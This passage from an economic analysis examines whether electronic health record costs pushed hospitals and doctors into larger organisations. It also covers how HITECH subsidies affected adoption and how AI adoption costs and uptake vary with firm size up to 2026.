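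System size is an obvious alternative explanation, since a large system can afford both good software and acquisitions. Lite controls for the size of each hospital but not the size of its system. The counting method makes this problem worse because every hospital in a buying system counts as an acquirer, so a purchase by a system with 50 hospitals would count 50 times. In 2008 there were 664 acquirers for 78 acquired hospitals.

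### When hospitals employ doctors

It is also unclear whether EHRs led to vertical integration between hospitals and doctors or the reverse. Haque finds that hospitals with a basic EHR were about 8 percentage points more likely to employ their doctors on salary. The correlation was weak but rose from 0.04 in 2008 to 0.11 in 2012, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Haque suggests that doctors and small hospitals may join a system so that the parent buys and installs the software, and that EHRs make staff easier to monitor, which makes employing them more attractive. But easier access to information could have the opposite effect, by letting separate organisations work together without merging. Haque doesn't claim to show that either trend caused the other, and a third factor could have caused both. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, for instance, encouraged doctors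 and hospitals to form groups that coordinate care, and such groups have more use for shared records.

In the body of the dissertation, Haque concludes that hospitals' EHR adoption was not linked to local market concentration, reporting a correlation of −0.003 for 2012. The abstract, however, says that hospitals in concentrated markets were more likely to adopt EHRs.

*The Effect of Hospital–Physician Integration on Health Information Technology Adoption* (Lammers, 2012) goes further than correlation, using data on 3,493 hospitals in 2008. Lammers argues that directly comparing hospitals is misleading because local conditions affect both whether they employ doctors and whether they adopt EHRs. Where running a practice is expensive, more doctors take hospital jobs. But the skilled staff who support an EHR are probably expensive there too, so hospitals are slower to buy one. This could hide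 a real link between employing doctors and adopting EHRs.

Lammers got around this by using state laws that forbid some hospitals to employ doctors. The laws are older than modern EHRs, so they should affect EHR adoption only through their effect on employment. Among hospitals bound by such a law, 15% reported employing doctors and 37% had an EHR. Among other hospitals, 40% employed doctors and 51% had an EHR. If the 25-point gap in employment explains the whole 14-point gap in EHRs, then employing doctors raises the chance of having an EHR by 14/25, or 56 percentage points. (Lammers counted any working hospital-wide system, which is probably why these shares are so much higher than Haque's figure for 2008.)

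That calculation ignores other differences between the two groups. For example, 24% of the bound hospitals were for-profit, compared with 9% of the rest, and for-profit hospitals were less likely to have EHRs. After adjusting for such differences, Lammers estimates that employing doctors raised the chance of having an EHR by 39 percentage points and of having computerised ordering by 24. Employing doctors had no clear effect on the use of financial modelling or other management software, which doesn't depend on doctors' cooperation. This makes it less likely that the bound hospitals were worse at adopting technology in general.

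The 39-point effect is hard to take at face value because the direct comparison gives 1.4. The larger estimate applies only to hospitals that would employ doctors if the law let them, and it relies on differences between states, which may also differ in their medical culture. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size because there is a clear reason for it. Federal anti-kickback laws limit how much a hospital can contribute to an independent doctor's software, but those limits don't apply once the hospital owns the practice. A hospital can also require its own employees to use the system.

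This evidence does not rule out an effect of EHRs on employment. Lammers's data come from a single year before the HITECH Act, and the method can only detect an effect of employment on EHR adoption.

### The doctors who joined larger organisations

The largest study of doctors is by Everson, Richards and Buntin (2019), who followed 291,234 office-based doctors between 2011 and 2016. They used records from Meaningful Use, the HITECH programme that paid doctors for using EHRs. To be paid, a doctor had to attest, or formally declare, that the practice used its EHR in certain ways, such as prescribing electronically.

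Among doctors who stayed independent throughout, 49% attested at least once, compared with 70% of those who were in larger organisations (group practices or hospital systems) throughout. Independent doctors were also much more likely to leave the programme. About half of those who attested between 2011 and 2013 did not do so in 2015, compared with fewer than 20% of hospital-employed doctors, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New research finds private practice physicians less likely to maintain electronic records*.

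The fixed-cost account fits these numbers well. Everson told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the later payments may have been too small to cover the cost of keeping up, particularly for doctors who couldn't spread it over a large organisation. A simpler explanation, which Everson also offered, is that independent doctors can leave a voluntary programme whenever they like, while managers can require employed doctors to stay. Doctors who stopped attesting may have kept using the same EHR, so the figures don't show that half of the early adopters abandoned the technology.

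Everson and colleagues found that doctors who moved into larger organisations were more likely to have attested to meaningful use of EHRs before they moved than doctors who stayed independent. If the cost of EHRs were driving doctors out of independent practice, we'd expect those who sold their practices to be mostly doctors who had failed to adopt them.

Everson suggests that doctors who were slow to adopt electronic records may not have had the option of joining a hospital system. A system might prefer a practice that already has working records, because it is easier to connect and its staff need less training. In that case, technology still affected who could sell, but it did so by making adopters more attractive to buyers, while slower practices stayed independent. Another possibility is that younger and more ambitious doctors were more likely both to buy an EHR and to attract a buyer.

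Doctors who had attested, unlike those who never had, knew how much work it took to meet the programme's requirements year after year, and some may have sold their practices to hand that work to somebody else. To test this, researchers would need to know whether doctors tended to sell soon after the requirements became stricter or the payments fell. They would also have to count practices that closed, because doctors who never attested and then retired would not be recorded as joining a larger organisation.

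The gap in attestation widened after doctors joined. Lite and Lammers found the same sequence in hospitals, where better use of IT followed integration.

### Referrals that follow the software

EHRs could also have weakened independent organisations by changing where patients go. This depends on interoperability, the ability of different organisations' software to exchange and use data. In 2022, only 8% of primary care doctors surveyed found it very easy to use information from an organisation with a different EHR vendor, compared with 38% when the vendor was the same. *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2024) gives these figures and examines what happens to patients as a result.

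Dix and colleagues followed pairs of hospitals through Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019. When one hospital switched to the other's records vendor, transfers of inpatients between them rose by 8% and referrals by 9–10%. The hospitals didn't transfer or refer more patients overall, so the extra patients would otherwise have gone elsewhere. They estimate that vendor changes redirected almost 100,000 Medicare transfers and 15 million referrals, representing $7.3 billion in Medicare spending.

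The effect remained when Dix and colleagues left out hospitals that changed owner, so it isn't explained by mergers, after which a new owner may both change a hospital's software and try to keep its patients within the hospital system. Changes of vendor that didn't bring a pair onto the same records system had no effect on patient flows, so the disruption of changing software doesn't explain it either.

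The shift was largest among hospitals that moved to Epic, whose systems exchange data with each other better than other major vendors' systems do. When Dix and colleagues simulated perfect data exchange between all EHRs, about 7.5% of transferred patients went to a different hospital, and smaller hospitals that don't use Epic gained patients and revenue. Sending patients to hospitals on the same system doesn't necessarily harm them, though. After two hospitals came to share a vendor, readmissions among patients referred between them fell by 11%.

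A small hospital can lose patients in this way even if it can afford its EHR, so subsidising the purchase wouldn't solve the problem. Joining a system that runs Epic would help, but so would buying Epic and staying independent. Dix and colleagues don't examine whether hospitals that lost referrals went on to sell, so the link from lost referrals to consolidation is plausible but untested. Their results also cover only hospitals, not doctors' offices.

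Vendors are only part of the problem, because hospitals whose software can share data may choose not to. Miller and Tucker (2014), in *Health Information Exchange, System Size and Information Silos*, studied 4,060 hospitals, mostly with data from 2007. Among hospitals that belonged to a system, 68% exchanged electronic patient data with others in the system, while 17% of all hospitals exchanged data with outsiders. Each additional local hospital in a system raised the chance of sharing internally by about 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of sharing externally by 0.5 to 0.7 points. At that rate, a hospital whose system had three more local hospitals would be about 2 points less likely to share with outsiders, a drop of roughly an eighth from the 17% average.

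Large systems may share less externally because their patients seldom go anywhere else, so they may have little to gain from it. Miller and Tucker suspect that these systems also fear losing patients. The drop in external sharing was steeper where patients' insurance made it easier to leave the system. This fits their suspicion, but they don't regard the evidence as conclusive.

They also describe a data exchange in Charleston, South Carolina, that its founders designed to address this fear. It covered only emergency departments, and a doctor had four hours to view a patient's outside records before they disappeared. Frank Clark, a founder, said the hospitals didn't want anyone mining the data or "trying to lure the patient to another facility".

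If large systems withhold data, an independent practice benefits less from its EHR than a practice inside one of those systems does from the same software. Data from 2007 predate the HITECH Act, so we can't use them to determine how much of this withholding continued after it.

### Other reasons to sell

The best-documented rival cause is how Medicare pays for care. *Effect of financial incentives on hospital-cardiologist integration and cardiac test location* (Yuan, Black and colleagues, 2023) examines common heart tests that a cardiologist can perform in an office or in a hospital's outpatient department. In 2004 Medicare paid about the same for both, $624 in an office and $627 in a hospital (in 2017 dollars). It then cut the office payment repeatedly because it believed cardiologists were ordering too many tests. By 2021 it paid $260 in an office and $750 in a hospital, nearly three times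 as much.

These were the same tests, often done by the same people. At Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, cardiologists tested office patients on the 23rd floor of a building and hospital patients on the 8th. When the gap in payments grew, the hospital moved the testing to the 8th floor.

A hospital can't legally pay independent cardiologists to move their tests, but it can employ them and tell them where to work. It can then use the higher payments to offer them better salaries. Yuan and colleagues found that the share of tests in hospital departments rose from 22% in 2009 to 44% in 2015. The share stayed at around 20% at three large health plans that received a fixed sum per patient and so had nothing to gain from moving tests. The proportion of cardiologists working for hospitals rose from 20% in 1999 to 60% in 2018, mostly after 2007.

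The comparison with the health plans is strong evidence that payments caused the tests to move. The evidence that payments also moved cardiologists into hospital employment is mainly timing, because the plans employed their doctors all along and can't serve as a control group. EHRs were spreading in the same years, so timing alone can't separate the two causes. But the number of cardiologists switching to hospital employment was already rising in 2008, three years before doctors could first attest for HITECH payments.

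The payment explanation also fits the dollar amounts better. At the top of Haque's range, an EHR costs a practice $32,000 per doctor over five years, or $6,400 a year. At 2021 payment rates, a cardiologist who performs 100 of these tests a year on Medicare patients would bring in about $49,000 more by doing them in a hospital department. The EHR figure leaves out the doctor's time, and few specialties have a payment gap this wide. Still, the software would probably have been a minor consideration for a cardiologist deciding whether to sell.

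Insurers gave doctors in every specialty a reason to sell their practices. Haque notes that practices that join a hospital get more leverage over what insurers pay, along with lower overheads and more predictable hours and income. In the AMA's 2024 survey, doctors whose practices had been sold cited payment rates more often than access to costly resources as a reason for the sale.

The effect of retirement is harder to separate from that of technology. Vanderbilt University Medical Center notes that independent doctors were ageing and retiring in greater numbers, which could explain some of the departures from Meaningful Use. A doctor near retirement might also close the practice a year or two early to avoid learning a new system. In that case, the EHR would have affected when the doctor left but would not have been the main reason for leaving.

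Hospitals were also hiring many more doctors before HITECH money arrived. Haque cites a survey in which the number of doctors employed by hospitals grew by 32% between 2000 and 2010. Hospitals accounted for 11% of the recruitment firm Merritt Hawkins's searches for doctors in 2004 and 63% in the year to March 2012. The share of searches for a doctor to open a practice or join a solo practitioner fell from 42% to 2%.

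The cost of EHRs also doesn't easily explain differences between specialties. Ophthalmologists needed electronic records as much as cardiologists did, and Haque doesn't give separate price ranges for the two. Yet in the AMA's 2024 survey, ophthalmologists were more than twice as likely as cardiologists to be in doctor-owned practices. Software costs may have been the deciding factor for some owners in both groups, but they can't explain a gap that wide unless EHRs were a much greater burden in cardiology.

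## Did government subsidies for electronic records help small practices keep up?

If the cost of electronic health records was pushing independent practices to sell, the HITECH Act's payments should have relieved some of the pressure. The payments sped up adoption at independent hospitals, which caught up with hospitals in larger systems. The evidence for doctors' offices is weaker, and in Florida's Medicaid programme most clinicians who took the first payment never earned a second.

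### What HITECH paid

Doctors could choose between two sets of payments. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid up to $44,000 per doctor over five years, while Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, paid up to $63,750 over six years, according to American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016). The first Medicaid payment was $21,250, for acquiring, installing or upgrading a certified system, according to Alexandre, Monestime and Alexandre's *The impact of county-level factors on meaningful use of electronic health records* (2024). To get the next payment, of $8,500, a clinician had to pass the Meaningful Use tests.

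Hospitals received far more. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes the formula, which started from $2 million a year and added $200 for each discharge from roughly the 1,150th to the 23,000th. Medicare paid the same percentage of that sum as its share of the hospital's inpatient days, and Medicaid did likewise if its share was above 10%. The payment then fell each year by a quarter of its original size, so a hospital collected 2.5 times the first payment over four years. A hospital with 7,000 discharges, a Medicare share of 55% and a Medicaid share of 17% would get about $2.3 million in the first year and $5.7 million in total.

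This formula favoured small hospitals. A hospital with 23,000 discharges had 20 times as many as one with 1,150, but its initial amount was only 3.2 times as large ($6.4 million versus $2 million). (Dranove and colleagues give a ceiling of $4.4 million, which appears to leave out the first $2 million.) Doctors' payments included no flat amount per practice, so a group of 100 doctors could collect 50 times as much as a practice of two, although both had to learn the same rules.

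Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020) report in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* that participating doctors received an average of $31,000 each, and participating hospitals $3.3 million. The doctors' average is close to $32,000, the top of Haque's range for the five-year cost of an EHR, but that cost excludes the owners' time. Over the life of the programme, 98% of eligible hospitals took part, compared with 60% of eligible office-based providers.

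Meaningful Use had three stages. In 2012, a doctor at Stage 1 had to meet 15 core requirements, such as keeping a current list of each patient's allergies, plus five more from a menu of ten. The doctor also had to report six measures of clinical quality. Stage 2 required more data exchange with other organisations, and Stage 3 focused on patients' health.

The government followed its payments with penalties in 2015, when doctors who didn't take part began to lose some of their Medicare income, as Lite, Gordon and Stern (2020) note in *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*. A hospital that didn't meet the program's requirements lost a quarter of that year's increase in Medicare rates, and the cut was due to rise to three quarters by 2020.

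### How much difference the money made to hospitals

Dranove and colleagues studied 854 hospitals that didn't belong to a system in 2008. They counted a hospital as an adopter once it had signed a contract for at least one of two advanced functions, electronic notes by doctors or computerised ordering. Adoption among these hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Among hospitals in systems, it rose from 55% to 77% over the same years, so independent hospitals closed a seven-point gap.

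Adoption was already rising before HITECH, so to isolate the effect of the money, Dranove and colleagues compared hospitals that the payment formula entitled to very different amounts relative to their operating costs. Adoption sped up more after 2008 at hospitals that could expect larger payments. A first-year payment worth 1% of operating costs raised a hospital's chance of adopting in a given year by about 12%. For the average hospital, the full payment raised that chance by about 70% from a base of 9.6% a year, though an effect as small as 22% would also fit the data.

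From these results, they estimate that 67% of independent hospitals would have adopted electronic records by 2011 without HITECH, so the subsidy added 10 percentage points. Extending the no-subsidy trend, they estimate that these hospitals would have reached the actual 2011 rate of 77% by 2013.

The extra adoptions were expensive because HITECH also paid hospitals that already had an EHR or were about to buy one. The average adopter received $6.2 million. For every 100 hospitals, the government paid 77 and changed the decision of 10, so each extra adoption cost $6.2 million × 77/10, or about $48 million. Haque put the price of installing an EHR in a 200-bed hospital at $20 million. Some of the $48 million bought better use of EHRs at the other hospitals, which this calculation ignores.

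Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) found a much larger effect by comparing hospitals that were eligible for the payments with those that weren't. Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* puts the numbers at 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible.

| Yearly rise in EHR adoption | 2008–2010 | 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
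| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Adler-Milstein and Jha attribute the difference between the two changes, 7.9 points a year before rounding, to HITECH. Over five years, that difference would total about 40 points, four times the effect that Dranove and colleagues found by 2011.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies define an EHR. Adler-Milstein and Jha used the American Hospital Association's survey, and the usual measure from that survey counts only hospitals with all ten components of a "basic" EHR. Everson, Rubin and Friedman found that only 9% of hospitals met this strict standard in 2008, although the median hospital had six of the ten components and 73% of hospitals said they had at least part of an EHR. Another 28% had eight or nine components. Those hospitals would have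 counted as new adopters once they added the missing one or two, so fairly modest upgrades could produce a large jump in measured adoption. On the looser measure that Dranove and colleagues used, adoption was already rising by six to eight points a year between 2006 and 2008, before Congress passed HITECH.

Adler-Milstein and Jha's estimate also depends on the assumption that, without HITECH, eligible hospitals would have followed the same trend as ineligible ones. But ineligible hospitals had barely begun to adopt EHRs, perhaps because they had less use for them, while eligible hospitals may have been about to speed up adoption on their own. If so, the estimate of HITECH's effect is too high.

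Dranove and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness. All of their hospitals were eligible for HITECH payments, so any effect the law had on all of them equally, such as making them worry about penalties, would look like part of the background trend. Their data also stop in 2011, the first year of payments. Only 8% of their hospitals were for-profit, and Adler-Milstein told Health Data Management that HITECH had an especially strong effect on for-profit hospitals.

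The true effect is probably between the two estimates. If HITECH had added 20 points by 2011 instead of 10, each additional adoption would have cost $24 million, which is still more than Haque's installation price. But even a two-year acceleration had some value for independent hospitals, because hospital systems were buying hospitals with weak technology at the time. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* reports that small, rural and non-teaching hospitals continued to lag despite the payments.

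### Weaker results in doctors' offices

The share of office-based doctors with an EHR rose from 42% in 2008 to 89% in 2015, according to *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records and Ambulatory Healthcare Quality Measures*. This rise alone doesn't show that HITECH worked, because new products often spread slowly at first and then quickly, even without a subsidy.

Mennemeyer and colleagues tested this with models of how products spread, using data from 2001 to 2013. In the simplest such model, the chance that a doctor without an EHR adopts one in a given year is p + qF, where F is the share of doctors who already have one, p measures how attractive the product is in itself, and q measures how much doctors copy each other. If p were 0.01 and q were 0.4, 5% of the remaining doctors would adopt in a year when F was 10%, and 21% would when F was 50%.

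Adoption of any EHR ended up at most 7 points higher than the models predicted without HITECH. The gap was not statistically significant, and it shrank or became negative in other versions of the analysis. Mennemeyer and colleagues found no substantial effect on adoption of "basic" systems. They concluded that doctors were mostly copying their peers or responding to mandates.

This lack of evidence for an effect does not rule one out. If the payments persuaded some doctors to adopt electronic records and their colleagues followed, the model would attribute the colleagues' adoption to imitation, even though HITECH had started the process.

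One survey suggests that the payments did encourage small practices to adopt electronic health records (EHRs). *Impact of the HITECH financial incentives on EHR adoption* (2016) covers 1,043 doctors in doctor-owned practices with no more than ten doctors, who rated how much the payments influenced them on a three-point scale. With each extra point, a doctor was about four times as likely to be in the middle of adopting an EHR in 2011, relative to remaining without one. But a doctor who was about to receive $44,000 had a reason to call the money important, even if the practice would have bought the software anyway.

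Alexandre and colleagues followed 8,415 Florida primary care providers who took the $21,250 adoption payment between 2011 and 2016. By 2018, only 42% had also collected the payment for meaningful use. The rate fell from 56.7% among those who enrolled in 2011 to 19.2% among those who did so in 2016.

Some of that fall is to be expected, since the 2016 group had only two years to qualify and the keenest providers probably signed up first. Providers may also have moved away or lost interest. Even so, fewer than a third of the 2013 group qualified in the five years they had. The evidence that a lack of resources was to blame is mixed. The odds of qualifying were about a third lower for providers in poor counties than for those elsewhere, which supports that explanation, but they were 80% higher for providers in rural counties than for those in cities.

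### Advice for small practices

Under HITECH, the government also funded 60 local organisations to run regional extension centres, modelled on the offices that have taught new methods to American farmers for more than a century. Their staff helped practices choose a system, reorganise their work around it and prepare for the Meaningful Use tests. Most centres charged nothing. The centres gave priority to small primary care practices and to those with many uninsured or Medicaid patients.

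Such advice reduces the fixed cost of adoption in the break-even formula, because an adviser who has learned the rules once can explain them to dozens of practices. One client told American Institutes for Research that small practices "don't have the resources of some larger organizations", which can give the job to a full-time employee.

Healthcare Innovation's *HSR releases REC study* (2014) reports that the centres recruited almost 134,000 primary care providers, or 44% of the national total. The programme cost a little over $700 million, or about $5,200 for each provider. That is a sixth of the average incentive payment to a doctor.

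American Institutes for Research evaluated the centres with a 2014 survey of primary care doctors. Among doctors without an earlier EHR, 89% of those who had worked with a centre adopted a system, compared with 58% of those who hadn't. Incentive payments went to 68% of the centres' clients and 12% of other doctors.

These gaps almost certainly overstate what the centres achieved, because doctors chose whether to enrol. American Institutes for Research compared doctors with similar practices and patients, but it couldn't measure how much they wanted an EHR. Its figures suggest that the centres' clients were keener from the start, as 35% of them had acquired their EHR by 2009, before any centre opened, compared with 21% of other doctors. A 2012 government audit found a smaller gap. Medicare doctors who worked with a centre were twice as likely to receive payments as those who didn't, according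 to Healthcare Dive.

The centres' clients also found the process about as hard as everyone else did. Just over half of each group had difficulty redesigning their work around the software. The advice may not have helped much, or it may have brought doctors who would otherwise have struggled more up to the average.

The grants were due to end by January 2016, and the centres' staff expected many practices to stall at Stage 1 after that, because the later stages were too hard to manage alone and few practices could or would pay for help. As the programme wound down, some advisers left for jobs at vendors, hospitals and health systems, so some of the expertise that the government had paid to share with small practices moved to large organisations.

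### The response of software suppliers

A subsidy for buyers can also attract sellers, and competition between sellers might make software cheaper for small practices. *HITECH Spurs EHR Vendor Competition and Innovation, Resulting in Increased Adoption* (2014) uses data from Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. The number of vendors with active users on the network rose from 96 in early 2009 to 229 in early 2012. But the ten largest vendors' share of users changed little, from 76.0% to 77.5%, so most of the new vendors were competing for less than a quarter of the market.

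Small practices' shift toward web-based (cloud) systems may matter more. In practices with one to five prescribers, between 6% and 12% of prescribers who adopted an EHR in 2008 chose a web-based system, compared with between 15% and 35% of those who adopted one in 2011. In large practices, the share rose only from 2–3% to 3–4%. The ranges are wide because Surescripts couldn't tell whether the software was web-based for nearly half of new users. Surescripts employees wrote the study with federal health officials, who had an interest in HITECH's success. Still, we'd expect this pattern if renting software helps small firms most.

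HITECH may have encouraged this shift, but web-based software was spreading in other industries at the same time. It is also hard to separate HITECH's effect on investment from wider trends. Lite, Gordon and Stern found that venture capital funds put $2.7 billion into American health IT companies between 2000 and HITECH's passage in February 2009, and $6.2 billion from then until August 2018. The value of these investments grew by 13.0% a year, compared with 6.9% for venture capital as a whole.

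Investors also backed younger companies. Seed-stage deals, the earliest kind, rose from 3% of health IT investments to 24%. But other IT companies saw a similar shift, and Lite adds in the later dissertation that European health IT companies did too, even though HITECH paid nothing to European hospitals. Lite concludes that the Act probably didn't cause the shift. Cheaper ways to start a software company, such as cloud computing, are a more likely explanation. This doesn't settle whether HITECH increased total investment.

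Having more vendors also had drawbacks for small practices. *Impact of the HITECH financial incentives on EHR adoption* warns that the market failed to settle on a dominant design while systems still couldn't exchange data easily. A small practice with a cheap EHR from a minor vendor could therefore meet the Stage 1 tests and still struggle to share records with the local hospital. The economist Michael Marlow goes further, arguing in a Mercatus Center working paper that the subsidies probably "locked in" immature technology. This claim is hard to test because we can't observe the software vendors would have built without HITECH.

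### Payments per head, per firm and per year

The earlier break-even example shows why the form of a subsidy matters as much as its size. The hypothetical tool costs a fixed $60,000 a year and saves $6,000 a year per professional after the subscription. Suppose the government offers one of three annual subsidies to firms that adopt it.

| Annual subsidy | Break-even size | Paid to a two-person practice | Paid to a 100-person firm |
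|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | – |
| $6,000 per professional | 5 | Nothing, as it still doesn't adopt | $600,000 |
| $24,000 per professional | 2 | $48,000 | $2.4 million |
| $48,000 per firm | 2 | $48,000 | $48,000 |

A subsidy of $6,000 per professional raises each professional's contribution to the fixed cost to $12,000, so the break-even size falls from ten professionals to five. The 100-person firm collects $600,000 for doing what it would have done anyway, while the two-person practice is still too small to break even and gets nothing. A flat subsidy of $48,000 per firm leaves $12,000 of the fixed cost, which two professionals can just cover. A per-head subsidy would have to reach $24,000 for the two-person practice to break even, and the 100-person firm would then receive $2.4 million.

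HITECH paid a subsidy for each doctor, while its hospital formula was closer to a flat payment per hospital. This may be one reason independent hospitals caught up while small practices had more trouble, though hospitals also had more staff to handle the requirements.

Flat payments also have drawbacks. Large firms could split themselves on paper to collect several of them. The payments can also support adoption that isn't worth its cost. In the example, the government spends $48,000 a year so that a two-person practice can use a tool that saves it $12,000. That makes sense only if patients or other practices also benefit, or if keeping the practice independent is worth the money.

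Either kind of subsidy can also end up with the vendor. If the government pays $6,000 a head and the vendor raises its subscription by $6,000, the break-even size goes back to ten. Dranove and colleagues thought this might have happened under HITECH, because seven vendors had 75% of the market, but they didn't test it.

Penalties can leave small practices worse off. Suppose firms that don't adopt the tool must pay $2,000 per person each year. Without a subsidy, adopting would cost the two-person practice $48,000 more than it saves, so it pays the $4,000 penalty instead. The 100-person firm was going to adopt anyway, so it pays no penalty.

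All the costs in this example recur every year. If the government pays the flat $48,000 only once, the two-person practice breaks even in the first year and loses $48,000 in the second unless it drops the tool. A one-off payment works only when most of the fixed cost is also one-off. For example, if the yearly fixed cost dropped to $10,000 after installation, the practice would gain $2,000 a year without further help.

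EHRs might have come close to that if practices had only needed to buy and install them. But Meaningful Use added work every year, and more of it with each stage. Over the same period, the Medicaid payment fell from $21,250 to $8,500 and then stopped, and the extension centres lost their funding just as Stage 2 began. HITECH covered much of the cost of getting an EHR, but small practices had to pay most of the recurring cost of compliance themselves. This may help explain why independent doctors left the programme at a higher rate than those employed by hospitals.

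## What does AI cost a small firm to adopt, and are large firms adopting it faster?

The recurring work around electronic health records seems to have strained small practices more than the software's price did. AI tools are cheaper to start using, and a solo lawyer can rent the same model as a firm of 1,000. Large firms still use AI more, but their lead has been roughly stable since spring 2026 in the Census Bureau's surveys. There is little evidence so far that AI has made firms of any size grow.

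### What a practice pays for

A small firm can buy a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which answers questions and drafts documents in any field, or a specialist tool that does one professional job, such as an AI scribe that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. In 2025 OpenAI listed ChatGPT's plan for small businesses at $25–30 per user a month (roughly $300–360 a year), and scribes aimed at small practices commonly cost about $100 per doctor a month (roughly $1,200 a year).

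Firms that build AI into their own software usually pay usage fees based on how much text the model reads and writes. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied business customers who pay this way for models from the AI company Anthropic. Their most common tasks tended to cost more than rarer ones, which suggests that they cared more about what a model could do than about its price. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and its early business customers probably included few small professional practices, such as dentists' offices.

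The table lists subscriptions and usage fees, which are the easiest costs to see, along with the other costs. Few firms measure these costs, so the table is a rough guide based on how the tools work.

| Cost | Depends mostly on | As models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Number of professionals | Falls for a given quality, though many firms will pay the same for a better model |
| Usage fees | Amount of work | Price per task falls, but firms find more tasks |
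| Choosing a tool | Fixed | Changes little, and new products mean choosing again |
| Connecting it to records | Fixed | May fall if AI can write the connecting software, but the records vendor has to allow access |
| Security and confidentiality review | Fixed | Changes little, and may rise for tools that act on their own |
| Checking output | Amount of work | Falls as errors become rarer, but not to zero |
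| Redesigning work and training staff | Partly fixed | Recurs when a new tool can do much more than the old one |
| Insurance | Number of professionals | Depends on how many claims insurers see |

Checking is the hardest of these to judge. The professional who signs a tax return or a prescription remains responsible for it, no matter who or what drafted it. As a tool makes fewer mistakes, its user can check less, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

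The time spent checking an AI tool's output can matter more to a small firm's break-even point than the subscription price. Suppose a specialist tool costs $1,200 a year per professional and saves each of them an hour a week, worth $6,900 a year at $150 an hour for 46 weeks. Suppose also that the owner spends 40 hours a year choosing the tool, reviewing its security and maintaining its setup, a fixed cost of $6,000. If each professional spends half of the saved hour checking the output, the firm needs 2.7 professionals to break even. Halving the subscription price lowers that number to 2.1, while halving the checking time lowers it to 1.5.

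Even with both improvements, a solo practitioner in this example would fall slightly short of breaking even (the break-even size is 1.3). The remaining obstacle is the 40 hours, which the practitioner could cut by copying a colleague's choice or by switching on an AI feature in software the practice already uses.

More ambitious uses cost more to set up. Appel and colleagues found that a model needs the right background information to do complex work, and they suggest some firms may have to modernise their data and reorganise before they can supply it. As with EHRs, a large group has more old systems to sort out, but it can hire people to do it.

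### How the costs compare with those of an EHR

Haque estimated that an electronic health record (EHR) system cost a practice $16,000–32,000 per doctor over five years, with half due upfront. A $100-a-month AI tool costs $6,000 over the same period, with no upfront payment. One dentist can also try an AI tool for a month and drop it, whereas an EHR works only if the whole office switches to it and transfers the patients' old records.

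Payments by small firms are consistent with this lower barrier. Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua (2026), in *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses*, tracked payments for AI services by 4.6 million small businesses that bank with Chase. The share that had ever paid for an AI service rose from 4.5% in 2022 to 17.7% in December 2025. Newer adopters initially spent less than earlier ones had, which Wheat and colleagues attribute to cheap entry-level services.

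Many of these firms kept paying. In 2025 there were nearly 1.8 consistent users for every sporadic one, up from about 1.2 in 2022–2023. Most paying firms (72%) used only one AI service. The data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, so they understate use, perhaps by a lot in professions where firms get AI from their records vendor.

The two technologies are more alike in the work needed to adopt them. Both require a practice to protect confidential data and change its routines, and cheaper software doesn't by itself lower the cost of doing either. A practice could avoid most of this work by using AI only for marketing copy and general questions, but it would miss much of the benefit.

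### Adoption by firm size

The best US figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every 12 weeks, it asks each of about 1.2 million businesses with employees whether it used AI in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of US firms using AI |
|---|---|
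| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Adoption barely varies with size among firms with fewer than 50 employees, and the smallest firms are slightly ahead of those with five to nine. This fits poorly with the fixed-cost explanation, which predicts that a three-person firm would lag well behind a 30-person one. But the survey counts any use, so a three-person firm qualifies as a user if its owner asks ChatGPT to tidy up letters, which has almost no fixed cost. The gap between firm sizes might be quite different for tools connected to a firm's client records.

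The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. In early May, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. In July the figures were 38.8% and 20.8%, according to a WeWork analysis that appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. The gap has stayed at around 17 or 18 percentage points since May.

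The gap in AI adoption between large and small firms probably won't close soon. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues find that the largest firms are also more likely to plan to adopt AI. Firms' plans have been a fairly good guide so far. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and WeWork's figure for AI use in July was 21.7%.

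Over a longer period, the gap between large and small firms has narrowed in relative terms. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, reports that fewer than 6% of firms in a 2018 survey used AI, but just over 18% did when firms were weighted by their number of workers, so that larger firms counted for more. Bonney and colleagues put these figures at 18% and 32% by early 2026. The weighted rate was therefore at least three times the unweighted rate in 2018, but less than twice it by early 2026. The comparison is loose because the 2018 survey covered five technologies, including driverless vehicles in factories and warehouses. Still, we would expect the relative gap to narrow if firms moved from AI they had to build or install to AI they could rent.

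Britain has a similar gap. Its statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more.

### How the question changes the answer

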